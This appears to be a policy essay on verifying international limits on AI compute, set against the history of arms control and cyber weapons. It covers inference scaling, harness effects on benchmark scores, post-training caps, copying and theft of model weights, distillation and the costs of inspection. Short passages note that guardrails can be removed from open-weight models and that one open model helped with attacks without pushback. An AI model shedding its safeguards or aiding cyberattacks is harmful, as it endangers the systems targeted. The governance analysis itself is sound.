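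Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers therefore have to test ideas in large runs, and a cap would prevent the largest tests. This should slow progress, but nobody has measured by how much. Improving data may take fewer large tests than developing a new design, and Ho suspects that most of the recent gains came from data. Developers can also get more from a finished model by running it for longer, which a cap on training would not limit.

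### Lower thresholds and limits on research

Governments could lower the cap as efficiency rises. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four cap training compute: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. To keep blocking the same models, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall to 10^24 within about six years if efficiency tripled every year, or within three years if it rose tenfold every year.

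Each reduction in the cap makes the agreement more intrusive. Verifiers might start with about a thousand large data centers but would end up monitoring tens of thousands of small ones, many of them in universities and ordinary companies. A lower cap would also forbid more harmless work. At 10^24 FLOP, it would have ruled out DeepSeek's model of September 2025. The parties would also have to agree on how quickly to lower the cap, although estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A state with an unusually efficient method would have a strong incentive not to disclose it.

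The alternative is to slow the research. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That is too pessimistic if the cap leaves a tenfold margin and the computing power needed keeps falling threefold a year, because the margin would last about two years. If it fell 60-fold a year, the margin would last about seven months, and he would be nearly right.

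He suggests that inspectors keep track of leading AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret program without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. States might keep inspectors out of classified programs, and even a state with no such program would struggle to prove that it had none. If AI systems learned to do the research, keeping track of people would achieve little.

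Limits on research would also give up AI's main verification advantage over cyber weapons, because counting hardware would no longer be enough. Inspectors would have to look for ideas, and for small experiments that may need only a few chips. A new training method can fit in a short document, which its owner can copy or hide as easily as malware. The two cases would not be identical, since a secret program would still need chips to test its ideas at larger scales.

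### How long the advantage lasts

Better algorithms have not yet made AI like cyber weapons, because training a leading AI model still takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. If the requirement started at 100,000 H100-equivalents and kept falling, one chip would be enough after ten and a half years at the threefold annual rate, or just under three years at the 60-fold rate. The trend may well flatten long before then.

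Verification would become harder much earlier. The median estimate is that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in one year, enough to supply one site of 100,000 chips. If a forbidden model needed only 1,000 chips, the same shipments could supply 140 sites, and a verifier would have to account for more than 99% of the chips to rule out even one. Verification can still work despite some gaps in the records if an agreement starts tracking chips while the requirement is high. If tracking starts after the requirement has fallen, verifiers have to find nearly every chip that has already been smuggled or lost.

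## Capability gained after a model is trained

A cap on training compute covers only the operations performed before a model's weights are finished. Developers can still make the model more capable after that. They can use more computation on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by running many attempts and keeping the best. They can train it further, using little computation compared with the original run. They can also improve the harness, the software that gives the model tasks and tools and stores its notes.

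A training cap does not cover extra computation per answer or better software, because neither changes the model's weights. It covers further training only if the treaty counts that training as part of the original run or limits it separately.

Compute could still limit capability even when a model improves after training, because a model needs chips to run as well as to train. But the limit would then depend on all computing, not just training, so verifiers would have far more to check.

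### Trading training for inference

Ord (2025), a researcher at the University of Oxford, explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* how extra inference could undermine training thresholds. He starts from the claim that building larger models brings smaller gains than it used to. The compute used to train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, but he cites reports that models much larger than GPT-4 brought only modest practical gains. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and its mathematics scores rose with the computation it used on each problem. Ord's conclusion holds whether or not the gains from larger models have really shrunk, because a training threshold has a gap if inference can replace training.

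How well it can replace training depends on the rate of exchange. Ord cites a 2023 estimate from Epoch AI that ten times the inference improves performance as much as three to ten times the training compute. He gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. Ten thousand is four factors of ten, so by Epoch AI's estimate the extra inference is worth between

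3^4 = 81 and 10^4 = 10,000

times the training compute. Ord's thousandfold gain is within that range. At the low end, the model would match one trained with only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which a cap of 10^26 would have allowed anyway.

The example also assumes that performance keeps rising over all four tenfold increases in inference compute. Ord concedes that it often levels off after a few, and that more compute then doesn't help. He says that developers keep finding ways to postpone the plateau, and that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini. But o3 was also a newer model with different training, so extra inference compute can't account for all of its higher scores. The gains are largest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

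A user could use 100,000 times the usual amount of inference on a few important tasks and the usual amount on the rest, whereas a larger model costs more to run on every task. The work can also be spread across several sites, because separate machines can make separate attempts. Ord therefore expects data center monitoring, customer checks and export controls to become less effective.

He would still keep training thresholds. Models above a threshold also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be above it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar view emerging among researchers, that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but can't be the only control.

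### Spending more on open mathematics problems

The most detailed recent evidence comes from mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

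Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different versions of the software around it. Astra solved five conjectures across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total. The original test cost roughly $20,000.

The budgets, the software and the number of attempts all varied, so these figures don't show that eleven times the money buys two and a half times the solutions. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the $220,000 spent, while 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures produced nothing. For two of the five conjectures it solved, Astra succeeded on every attempt, once for as little as $47. Much of the money was therefore spent because nobody knew in advance which problems Astra could solve.

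An accounting error allowed a cleaner comparison of the same model and software at two budgets. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that their software calculated Astra's costs using an older model's prices, which were about half as high, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran until they had cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved a third conjecture in that run for $405, but the official score excludes it. Nearly doubling the budget therefore raised the number of solutions from two to three. One extra solution is weak evidence, and Astra might have used its budget differently if it had been shown the true amount.

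Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", but they leave a systematic test to future work. Their results also don't settle the question that matters most for a treaty, which is whether heavy inference can lift a weaker model to a stronger one's level, as Ord's example requires. The four weaker models solved nothing for $300, and only Astra got the extra attempts.

The September count is out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. That is rapid progress, but the count alone doesn't show whether it came from more computing at inference or from a better model.

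### Better software around the same weights

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that earlier work remains available.

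| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The run that scored 99.9% cost 28% less in computing than the one that scored 62.7%. Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort, so the gain came from software.

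The two scores are not before-and-after results, and they can't be mixed when comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier model had used the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar changes to the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's results for Astra also suggest that such changes raise scores.

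It is debatable how much of this capability is new. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, which the Standard harness discards, so the Provider Adapter may mostly restore an ability that the Standard harness suppressed. Either way, inspectors who test a declared model with basic software could badly underestimate what its owner can do with it.

A harness is also ordinary code that a programmer can write on a laptop and send anywhere, so a treaty to limit harnesses would have the same search problem as a treaty on malware.

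### A limit on further training

Further training, which developers call post-training, changes a model's weights, and one draft treaty sets a separate limit on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at MIRI, would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement would count as post-training. The drafters estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have published weights, so the drafters consider it infeasible to stop people using them, but they think a treaty could prevent large modifications.

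A limit of 10^23 still permits a lot of training. At six operations per weight for each token, a model with 100 billion weights could train on

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 170 billion tokens

before reaching it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the training that teaches a model to make use of longer reasoning can take very few examples and little compute, and still improve performance significantly. Large budgets may add less. Ord puts the post-training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the proposed limit, and sees no great improvement from it, though he calls this evidence inconclusive. If both observations hold generally, the limit would block the expensive gains and let many of the cheap ones through.

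Anyone planning a run of more than 10^22 FLOP would first have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. The body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. To catch unreported runs, inspectors would rely on the monitoring of power, network traffic and declared work described earlier.

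Small clusters are the weak point, because the draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Its drafters calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, which makes a new training run above the ban impractically slow. At that speed, however, a forbidden post-training run of 10^23 FLOP would take only 73 days. The drafters consider halving the permitted cluster to eight chips, but that would only double the time. The limit also applies to each run separately, so the parties would need a rule for adding up several smaller runs on the same model.

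Developers can also use extra inference to produce better weights. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, which made the next round of searching stronger. The finished system was rated 5,185 with the search. Without it, the rating was 3,055, which is still professional level.

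Ord thinks the same cycle might work for language models, although he had not seen a company succeed with it by October 2025. The cycle could use most of its computation to generate examples and little to adjust weights, so a limit that counted only the adjustments would miss most of the computation. The draft treaty defines training to include self-play and reinforcement learning, so inspectors would presumably have to count the inference they involve.

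### Limiting inference as well

Inference runs on chips too, so a treaty could limit all large-scale computing. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests estimating capability from a weighted sum of logarithms:

a log T + b log I

Here T is training compute, I is inference compute, and a and b are their respective weights. In Ord's example, increasing inference compute 10,000-fold has the same effect as increasing training compute 1,000-fold, which would make b three-quarters of a.

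Training compute (T) is fixed when training ends, but users choose the amount of inference compute (I) again for every task, so inspectors could not work out the sum from a description of the model. They would have to watch how people used it. Ord suggests a simpler rule that would apply a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, to models post-trained for heavy inference. He acknowledges that this would make the threshold less clear-cut. He also suggests testing models with large inference budgets, which would address the underestimation problem but wouldn't reveal how people used the models later.

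Monitoring inference would mean monitoring ordinary commercial use of AI. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that inference uses about four times as much compute as training, and predicts that its share will grow. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training only have to establish that this computation is not training, but to enforce a limit on dangerous inference they would have to find out what the computation is for. The records they examined would include patients' medical questions and companies' unreleased code.

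The drafters at MIRI think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. This is one reason they want a halt before a dangerous model exists. AI companies already screen requests for signs that a user is trying to make a biological weapon, but the drafters doubt that anyone knows how complete this screening is.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their patterns of computation converge. It also found no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

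A cap on the total number of chips would avoid these problems, because it would restrict both training and inference without anyone having to read customers' data. But it would have to reduce commercial service to limit inference much. A cap high enough to avoid that would also leave enough chips for small forbidden projects.

### Millions of users and one operation

The amount of hardware needed for inference depends on how many copies of a model are working at once. Suppose one H100 can produce 500 tokens per second in total, and each copy writes 50 tokens per second. These are round numbers for illustration, and real speeds vary widely with the model.

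| Use | Tokens per day | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies working nonstop | 4.3 billion | 100 |
| 1,000 copies, each making 100 attempts at every task | 430 billion | 10,000 |
| 100 million people, 10,000 tokens each | 1 trillion | 23,000 |

The public service in the last row would need 40 to 50 MW, and more during busy hours. Its owner could split the chips among several sites, but could hardly hide a service with 100 million users. The hundred chips in the first row would fit in a single container, too small for satellites to pick out.

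Large operations are easier to find when each task requires heavy inference. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times the inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. A state that wanted a thousand AI researchers, and could get the necessary quality only from repeated attempts, would need 10,000 chips instead of 100. A satellite search might find a site that large if it were not disguised.

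A state with one problem to solve does not have this handicap. Astra's proof of one Erdős conjecture cost $617 and took 41 hours, or about $15 an hour. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that pays for five chips. The whole $220,000 would rent about 30 chips, or four servers, for 100 days. The conversion is rough, because OpenAI's prices cover more than chip rental and its customers share hardware. Anyone running the model alone would also need enough chips to hold all its weights. Even so, the estimated hardware is thousands of times smaller than a frontier training cluster.

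The operation could also run inside a declared data center. If 100 chips were doing forbidden work alongside the 23,000 serving the public, about 690 random checks would have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of them. An inspector could manage that many checks, but would then have to recognise the work as forbidden, and a single step in a weapons project may look like an ordinary question about chemistry or code.

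## Trained models that can be copied like code

Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who gets a copy can use it for a forbidden task on chips other than the ones that trained the model. The fifth premise of the argument is that limits on AI remain effective after training ends.

### A trillion parameters in fourteen minutes

Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. The file is still small enough to download, and anyone has been able to get it since October 29 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

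If each parameter takes one byte, the file is 1.05 terabytes. A network link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second:

(1.05 × 10^12 bytes) ÷ (1.25 × 10^9 bytes per second) = 840 seconds, or 14 minutes

Links of that speed are common in data centers. Sending the file over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 23 hours, and a person could also carry it on a pocket-sized drive.

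To run the model at a useful speed, the chips normally have to hold all its weights in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight H100s each have 1,280 gigabytes in total. That fits the weights and leaves about 230 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. The two servers draw roughly 20 kW.

This minimum depends more on memory than on speed. Large 4 consists largely of 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and each step uses only four of them and one shared expert. Each step therefore uses about 52 billion parameters, but the next may need different ones, so all the model's parameters stay loaded in memory.

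Training took far more hardware. Exame reports that it used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and The Straits Times' *France's Mistral unveils 'Le Chonk', its latest model in sovereign AI push* reports 4,000 over two months. If each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s and worked as efficiently as in the earlier examples, the run took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP on the equivalent of 9,500 H100s. That is about 600 times the hardware needed to run one copy, which is two servers that fit in a closet. The training cluster would have needed around 10 MW, close to the smallest size that satellite images reliably reveal.

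Developers can shrink the file further by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* lists the sizes of the compressed versions.

| Bits per parameter | Size | Time to send at 10 Gbit/s | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 14 minutes | 16 H100s |
| 4 | 610 GB | 8 minutes | 4 of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips |
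| 2 | 302–378 GB | 4–5 minutes | A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory |

The Mac Studio is a desktop computer. Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how the model's 2-bit version compares with the original, so it may be much worse. Even without compression, one copy needs 16 H100s, the number that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

### Models that developers publish

Mistral lets anyone use and modify Large 4. menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* says that only companies selling access to the model as a service need a separate license. Mistral stresses that nobody can switch off the published weights centrally, according to the-geek.ru's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами*.

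Closed models are easier to control because customers send their requests to the developer's servers. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) notes that the US government temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June 2026. The government could not have done the same to a model that people had already downloaded.

Publication also weakens safeguards. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests, but the company warns that downloaded copies don't automatically include the protections on its own servers. Users can remove the guardrails from an open model, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real cyberattacks easier.

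The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). It compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models that performed similarly. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's later *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, gives a gap of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open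 model. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to public tests, intentionally or not. But people who test Chinese models privately often run them through outside hosting companies, and a poorly configured host could make a model look worse than it is. If the factor of two applies to Epoch AI's estimate, the lag is closer to eight months than four.

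Most of these open models were built separately rather than copied from closed ones. The lag is therefore the time it takes another developer to build a model of similar ability and release it openly. A training cap would also restrain that developer if its government enforced the cap.

An agreement could also forbid publishing models. A breach would be easy to detect because a published model is public, but by then people would have copies, so officials would have to act before release. Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 through its own servers on October 6, and planned to test it with security specialists and public authorities before publishing the weights. Officials who objected would have had 23 days to stop the release.

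### Stealing a model and guarding it

A developer that keeps its weights closed has to protect them from theft. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes five security levels that RAND researchers defined for this purpose in 2024. The first protects against amateurs and untargeted attacks. The fifth has to withstand the most capable state operations, which have more than 1,000 staff. Such an operation could spend years trying to hack the developer, recruiting its employees, planting flaws in hardware, and analysing the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

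A developer can protect the weights in much the same way as military secrets. It can keep them on computers with no outside connection, in a sealed and guarded building, and require two people to approve any sensitive step. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, said most staff would not have to work under these restrictions because few tasks require direct access to the full weights.

A model that serves customers is harder to protect because it must connect to the outside world. Nevo said in 2025 that developers had no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody could extract its weights. By then, researchers had recovered whole parts of one OpenAI model only by sending it queries. Cryptographers, by contrast, have decades of evidence that a system can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it.

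The size of the file helps the guards somewhat. If outgoing traffic were limited to one megabyte per second, the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed for traffic between groups of chips, a thief would need 12 days to send out Large 4's weights. But a popular service cannot operate under such a low limit. In the earlier example, 100 million users received a trillion tokens a day, or 4 terabytes of text at about four bytes per token. A thief who could hide the weights in 1% of this traffic could take them all in 26 days.

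Because of the rise of open models since RAND defined its levels, stealing a closed model that is more than several months old now gives a thief little general ability that they could not get by downloading an open one. The newest models remain worth stealing, and they are the ones an agreement is most likely to restrict.

Good security protects the developer from outsiders, but that is only part of what a treaty needs, because a treaty partner also worries that the developer's own government will move a copy to an undeclared site. Guards would not stop that government and might help it. Checks on where chips are would not show which weights had reached them. To establish that no second copy exists, inspectors would have to search the state's networks and storage for a file, which is the same search that makes limits on cyber weapons so hard to verify.

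### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation, the shortcut behind some of the fast catch-up rates discussed earlier, requires a model's outputs but not its weights. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek used it to build R1 from OpenAI's o1. AI Frontiers describes the method as a partial reconstruction of the original model's weights, but the new model has its own weights, so an inspector who compared the two sets of weights would find no match.

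Distillation can need very little hardware if the developer starts from an existing open model. Suppose the student has 50 billion weights and trains on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers. At six operations per weight for each token, the training takes

6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 3 × 10^21 FLOP

Sixteen H100s could do that in five and a half days. The run is also well below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval. At Mistral's price for Large 4 output, $2.10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $21,000. Many closed models cost more, but probably not enough to deter a government.

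The company that owns the stronger model has the best chance of noticing that someone is using its answers to train another model. It can look for customers who request enormous numbers of answers, though a customer can divide the requests among many accounts. Counting chips would do almost nothing to help detect this kind of copying.

It is less clear how much of a model's ability distillation transfers. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they used a benchmark based on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. The benchmark measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, and Kimi K3 scored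 far lower, although it outperformed GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A plausible mechanism is that closed models refuse to write attacks for ordinary customers, so a student model has few attack examples to learn from. But evidence from a single model isn't enough to separate this effect from differences in data or training compute. Kimi K3, the weaker model, was also less restricted, since it helped with attacks without any pushback.

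Distillation is therefore most worrying to a verifier when it copies abilities that closed models display freely in their outputs. A stolen copy of a model, by contrast, has all the original's abilities, including any that the developer's safeguards kept from customers.

### Copies still need chips

Whoever has the weights still has to run them somewhere, so a limit on hardware also limits how many copies can work at once. With the earlier round figures, 16 H100s could produce 8,000 tokens per second, enough for about 160 tasks at a time. A state that wanted to run 100,000 tasks at once would need 10,000 chips, and a service for millions of people would need even more. Limits on hardware can restrict large-scale use even after the weights have leaked.

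They are much less useful against a small project. One installation of Large 4 needs sixteen chips, less than one-millionth of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips. If verifiers accounted for 99.9% of those chips, the remaining 20,200 would be enough for about 1,260 installations. Compressing the model would allow more, and a version that runs on a desktop computer would not need any of the missing chips.

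The user does not have to hide the hardware either. Sixteen chips in a commercial data center are a small order, and running a published model is ordinary. If an agreement banned a specific model, the data center could look for its weights, but a hash would identify only an exact copy. Inspectors would have to compare the weights directly or test how the model behaves to recognise an altered copy, and a user could alter it further to frustrate both methods.

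The fourth premise, that compute limits capability, still holds for the total work that copied models can do, but it fails for dangers that require only one success, such as finding a serious flaw in a power company's software.

### Acting before training finishes

An agreement could avoid much of this problem by controlling a model before anyone can copy it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that would ban training runs above a set amount of compute unless the parties declared them in advance and monitored them. A joint technical body would compare authenticated records of chip use with chip inventories, and could request access if the evidence looked suspicious. Declared runs could continue because the main aim is to warn each side of what the other is developing.

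Limits on training are easier to verify than limits on copying because training takes much longer. Large 4 took about two months to train and would take 14 minutes to copy. A verifier who needs a month to discover a violation can still interrupt a two-month training run, but has no realistic chance of intercepting the finished file while it is being copied.

However, the threshold has to be low enough for the model in question. By the rough estimate above, Large 4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would not have covered it. A threshold of 10^25 would, but Shavit's inspections guarantee detection only when an undeclared run reaches twice the limit, and Large 4 would have reached that point at about the end of its training. Requiring developers to declare runs in advance helps because an inspector who finds a large undeclared run can ask questions before it crosses the limit.

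A stopped training run also leaves files behind, because developers save copies of the weights during training so that they can resume after a fault. Suppose inspectors stop a 100-day run on 10,000 chips after 80 days. The remaining work is 200,000 chip-days, and someone with the latest saved copy could finish it on 2,000 hidden chips in another 100 days. An order to stop would have to cover the saved weights, and inspectors would again have to confirm that nobody had kept a copy.

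Acting early does not remove open-weight models released before an agreement starts, which will remain available to use and train further. The lag of four to eight months is another reason not to wait for a closed model to demonstrate a danger, since an open-weight equivalent may soon follow. Daley's agreement also depends on both sides expecting any lead to be temporary. A government that expected a lasting advantage from its next training run would have little reason to announce it.

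### How closely a copied model resembles malware

Trained models and malware are both very easy to copy, so a verifier who sees one copy deleted cannot tell whether others remain. If a state promises to destroy its last copy, the verifier cannot be certain that it did.

Zimmermann could print his encryption program as a single book, but Large 4's weights would fill about 350 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. That difference would make copying the weights on paper impractical. It matters much less on a network, where the larger size adds a few minutes to the transfer and might trigger an alarm on a well-guarded system.

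Disclosure can make a cyber weapon useless, as Roguski explained, but it does not disable a model. If a rival obtains the weights of a state's model, the rival can use the model too, but the state's own copy works as well as before.

A model's general skill also survives repairs to its targets, although it will become less impressive as newer models appear. If defenders repair every flaw a model has found, its owner can set it to look for others. In that respect a copied model is more like a team of hackers than a stock of cyber weapons, which stop working once the flaws they exploit are repaired.

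Malware runs mostly on the victim's computers, so the attacker needs few of its own. A model needs its user's chips for as long as it runs, and verifiers can sometimes detect a large operation from its hardware. This difference helps verifiers only with large operations, because two servers use too little power to stand out.

Verifiers have another advantage if a state really does give up its copies of a model. A programmer may be able to recreate a destroyed cyber weapon from memory, which was part of Borghard and Lonergan's case against counting such weapons. Nobody can rewrite a trillion parameters from memory, so a state without a copy would have to retrain the model or distill it from another one. Verifiers may be able to detect the compute used for retraining, but they may not be able to detect distillation.

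Models that write malware make it harder to compare limits on AI with limits on cyber weapons. Large 4 scored 51% on an index of how well models find, reproduce and safely fix flaws in code, and finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking lag between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare. To enforce a treaty keeping such a model out of a state's hands, inspectors would have to find a file that its owner can copy in minutes. The model can also help replace cyber weapons that stop working when defenders patch the flaws they depend on.

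## What inspection reveals to a rival

Every check on a data center gives the verifier some information unrelated to compliance. The argument's sixth premise is that governments can tolerate this. They refuse to accept similar disclosure when the checks are for cyber weapons, because inspectors who search a state's networks for hidden weapons also learn where those networks are weak.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. In Daley's summary of their account, the access a state needs to judge whether its adversary is complying may also expose weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. Suppose a treaty limits how many bombers each side may have. An inspector who visits an air base to count them also sees the fuel tanks and the gaps in the fence. If one government needs more access than the other can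 safely give, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with fewer bombers.

The conflict between verification and secrecy is mild when a state can check compliance with its own satellites. It is worst when inspectors must visit a site that does both forbidden and permitted work, such as a data center that serves an army and a search engine on the same chips.

### Telling weapons from civilian technology

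Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rate technologies on two dimensions to determine which ones make this conflict severe. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and it determines how much else inspectors will see.

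They rated 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves since the industrial revolution. Some of the results are below.

| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell** | Long-range missiles: negotiators had several workable ways to verify limits | Warships and aircraft: agreements relied on national intelligence or restricted access |
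| **Military use is hard to tell** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intensive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows why the dimensions have to be separate. A civilian nuclear program can hide a military one, so inspectors have to look closely, but they mostly see nuclear technology. Inspectors looking for cyber weapons would have to look just as closely at computers that the state also uses for everything else. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of close inspection and broad exposure the "dead zone".

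Their appendix also gives quick ratings to technologies left out of the data because they are not weapons in themselves. It rates both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Taken literally, these ratings put AI's hardware in the dead zone with cyber weapons, which would undermine the argument that hardware makes limits on AI easier to verify.

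The ratings are too broad to settle the question. The "semiconductors" category includes the chips in washing machines and is much broader than AI data centers. Vaynman and Volpe also caution that states have had little reason to limit most of the excluded technologies, so the lack of treaties on them is weak evidence about whether inspection would have worked.

### Where AI data centers fit

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical properties, how states develop it, how they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version to military use. Warships are easy to distinguish from merchant ships by these criteria. They differ in size, shape and material, and disguising a warship as a merchant ship takes substantial modifications that make it a worse warship.

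Military use of AI data centers is hard to distinguish from civilian use because the same hardware does both, and converting a site may only require loading a different file. The two would be easier to tell apart if armed forces kept all their AI chips on military bases, but they can also rent commercial capacity.

The rating improves if the treaty caps training compute for military and civilian users alike, because the verifier then has to recognise a large training run but does not have to know who ordered it. Outsiders can usually tell a very large AI data center from a warehouse, and inspectors may be able to distinguish training from inference by taking measurements inside the building. If the treaty caps the number of chips instead, inspectors do not need to know what the chips are calculating.

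AI chips are highly integrated into both civilian and government work, whichever limit a treaty sets, even though they are concentrated in relatively few buildings and companies. One data center may handle hospital records, a company's unreleased model and an intelligence agency's intercepts, while a uranium enrichment plant makes one product.

AI data centers therefore belong in the right-hand column of the table, and their row depends on the limit. A cap on chips puts them close to warships, while a ban on military use puts them in the dead zone. A cap on training puts them somewhere in between, because inspectors would need to see something of the work itself to confirm it. Daley reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning, placing large training clusters between missile silos, which are large and fixed in place, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines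 or biological agents.

Extensive access does not make a treaty workable in the dead zone. After the First World War, the Versailles Treaty restricted Germany's production of arms, and the Allies set up intrusive on-site inspections. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. The Allied committee told its inspectors to separate general-purpose machines from those meant especially for war material, such as lathes for gun barrels. But many machines did both jobs, and Germany argued that it needed its factories to pay reparations. Vaynman and Volpe note that treaties imposed on a defeated country are poor tests of their theory, because the imbalance of power may matter more than the technology. The case still illustrates a practical difficulty, since inspectors could enter a factory and be unable to tell whether its machines were meant for military production.

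### Photographing a site and breaking into a network

A satellite can photograph a data center without touching it. The owner may dislike being watched, but the camera cannot switch off the cooling.

A state that breaks into a rival's network to monitor it has to leave a program there that reports back, and the same access would let the state delete files or shut down machines. Defenders who find the program can't tell whether the intruder was counting weapons or preparing to attack when a war begins, and the intruder may not have decided how to use the access.

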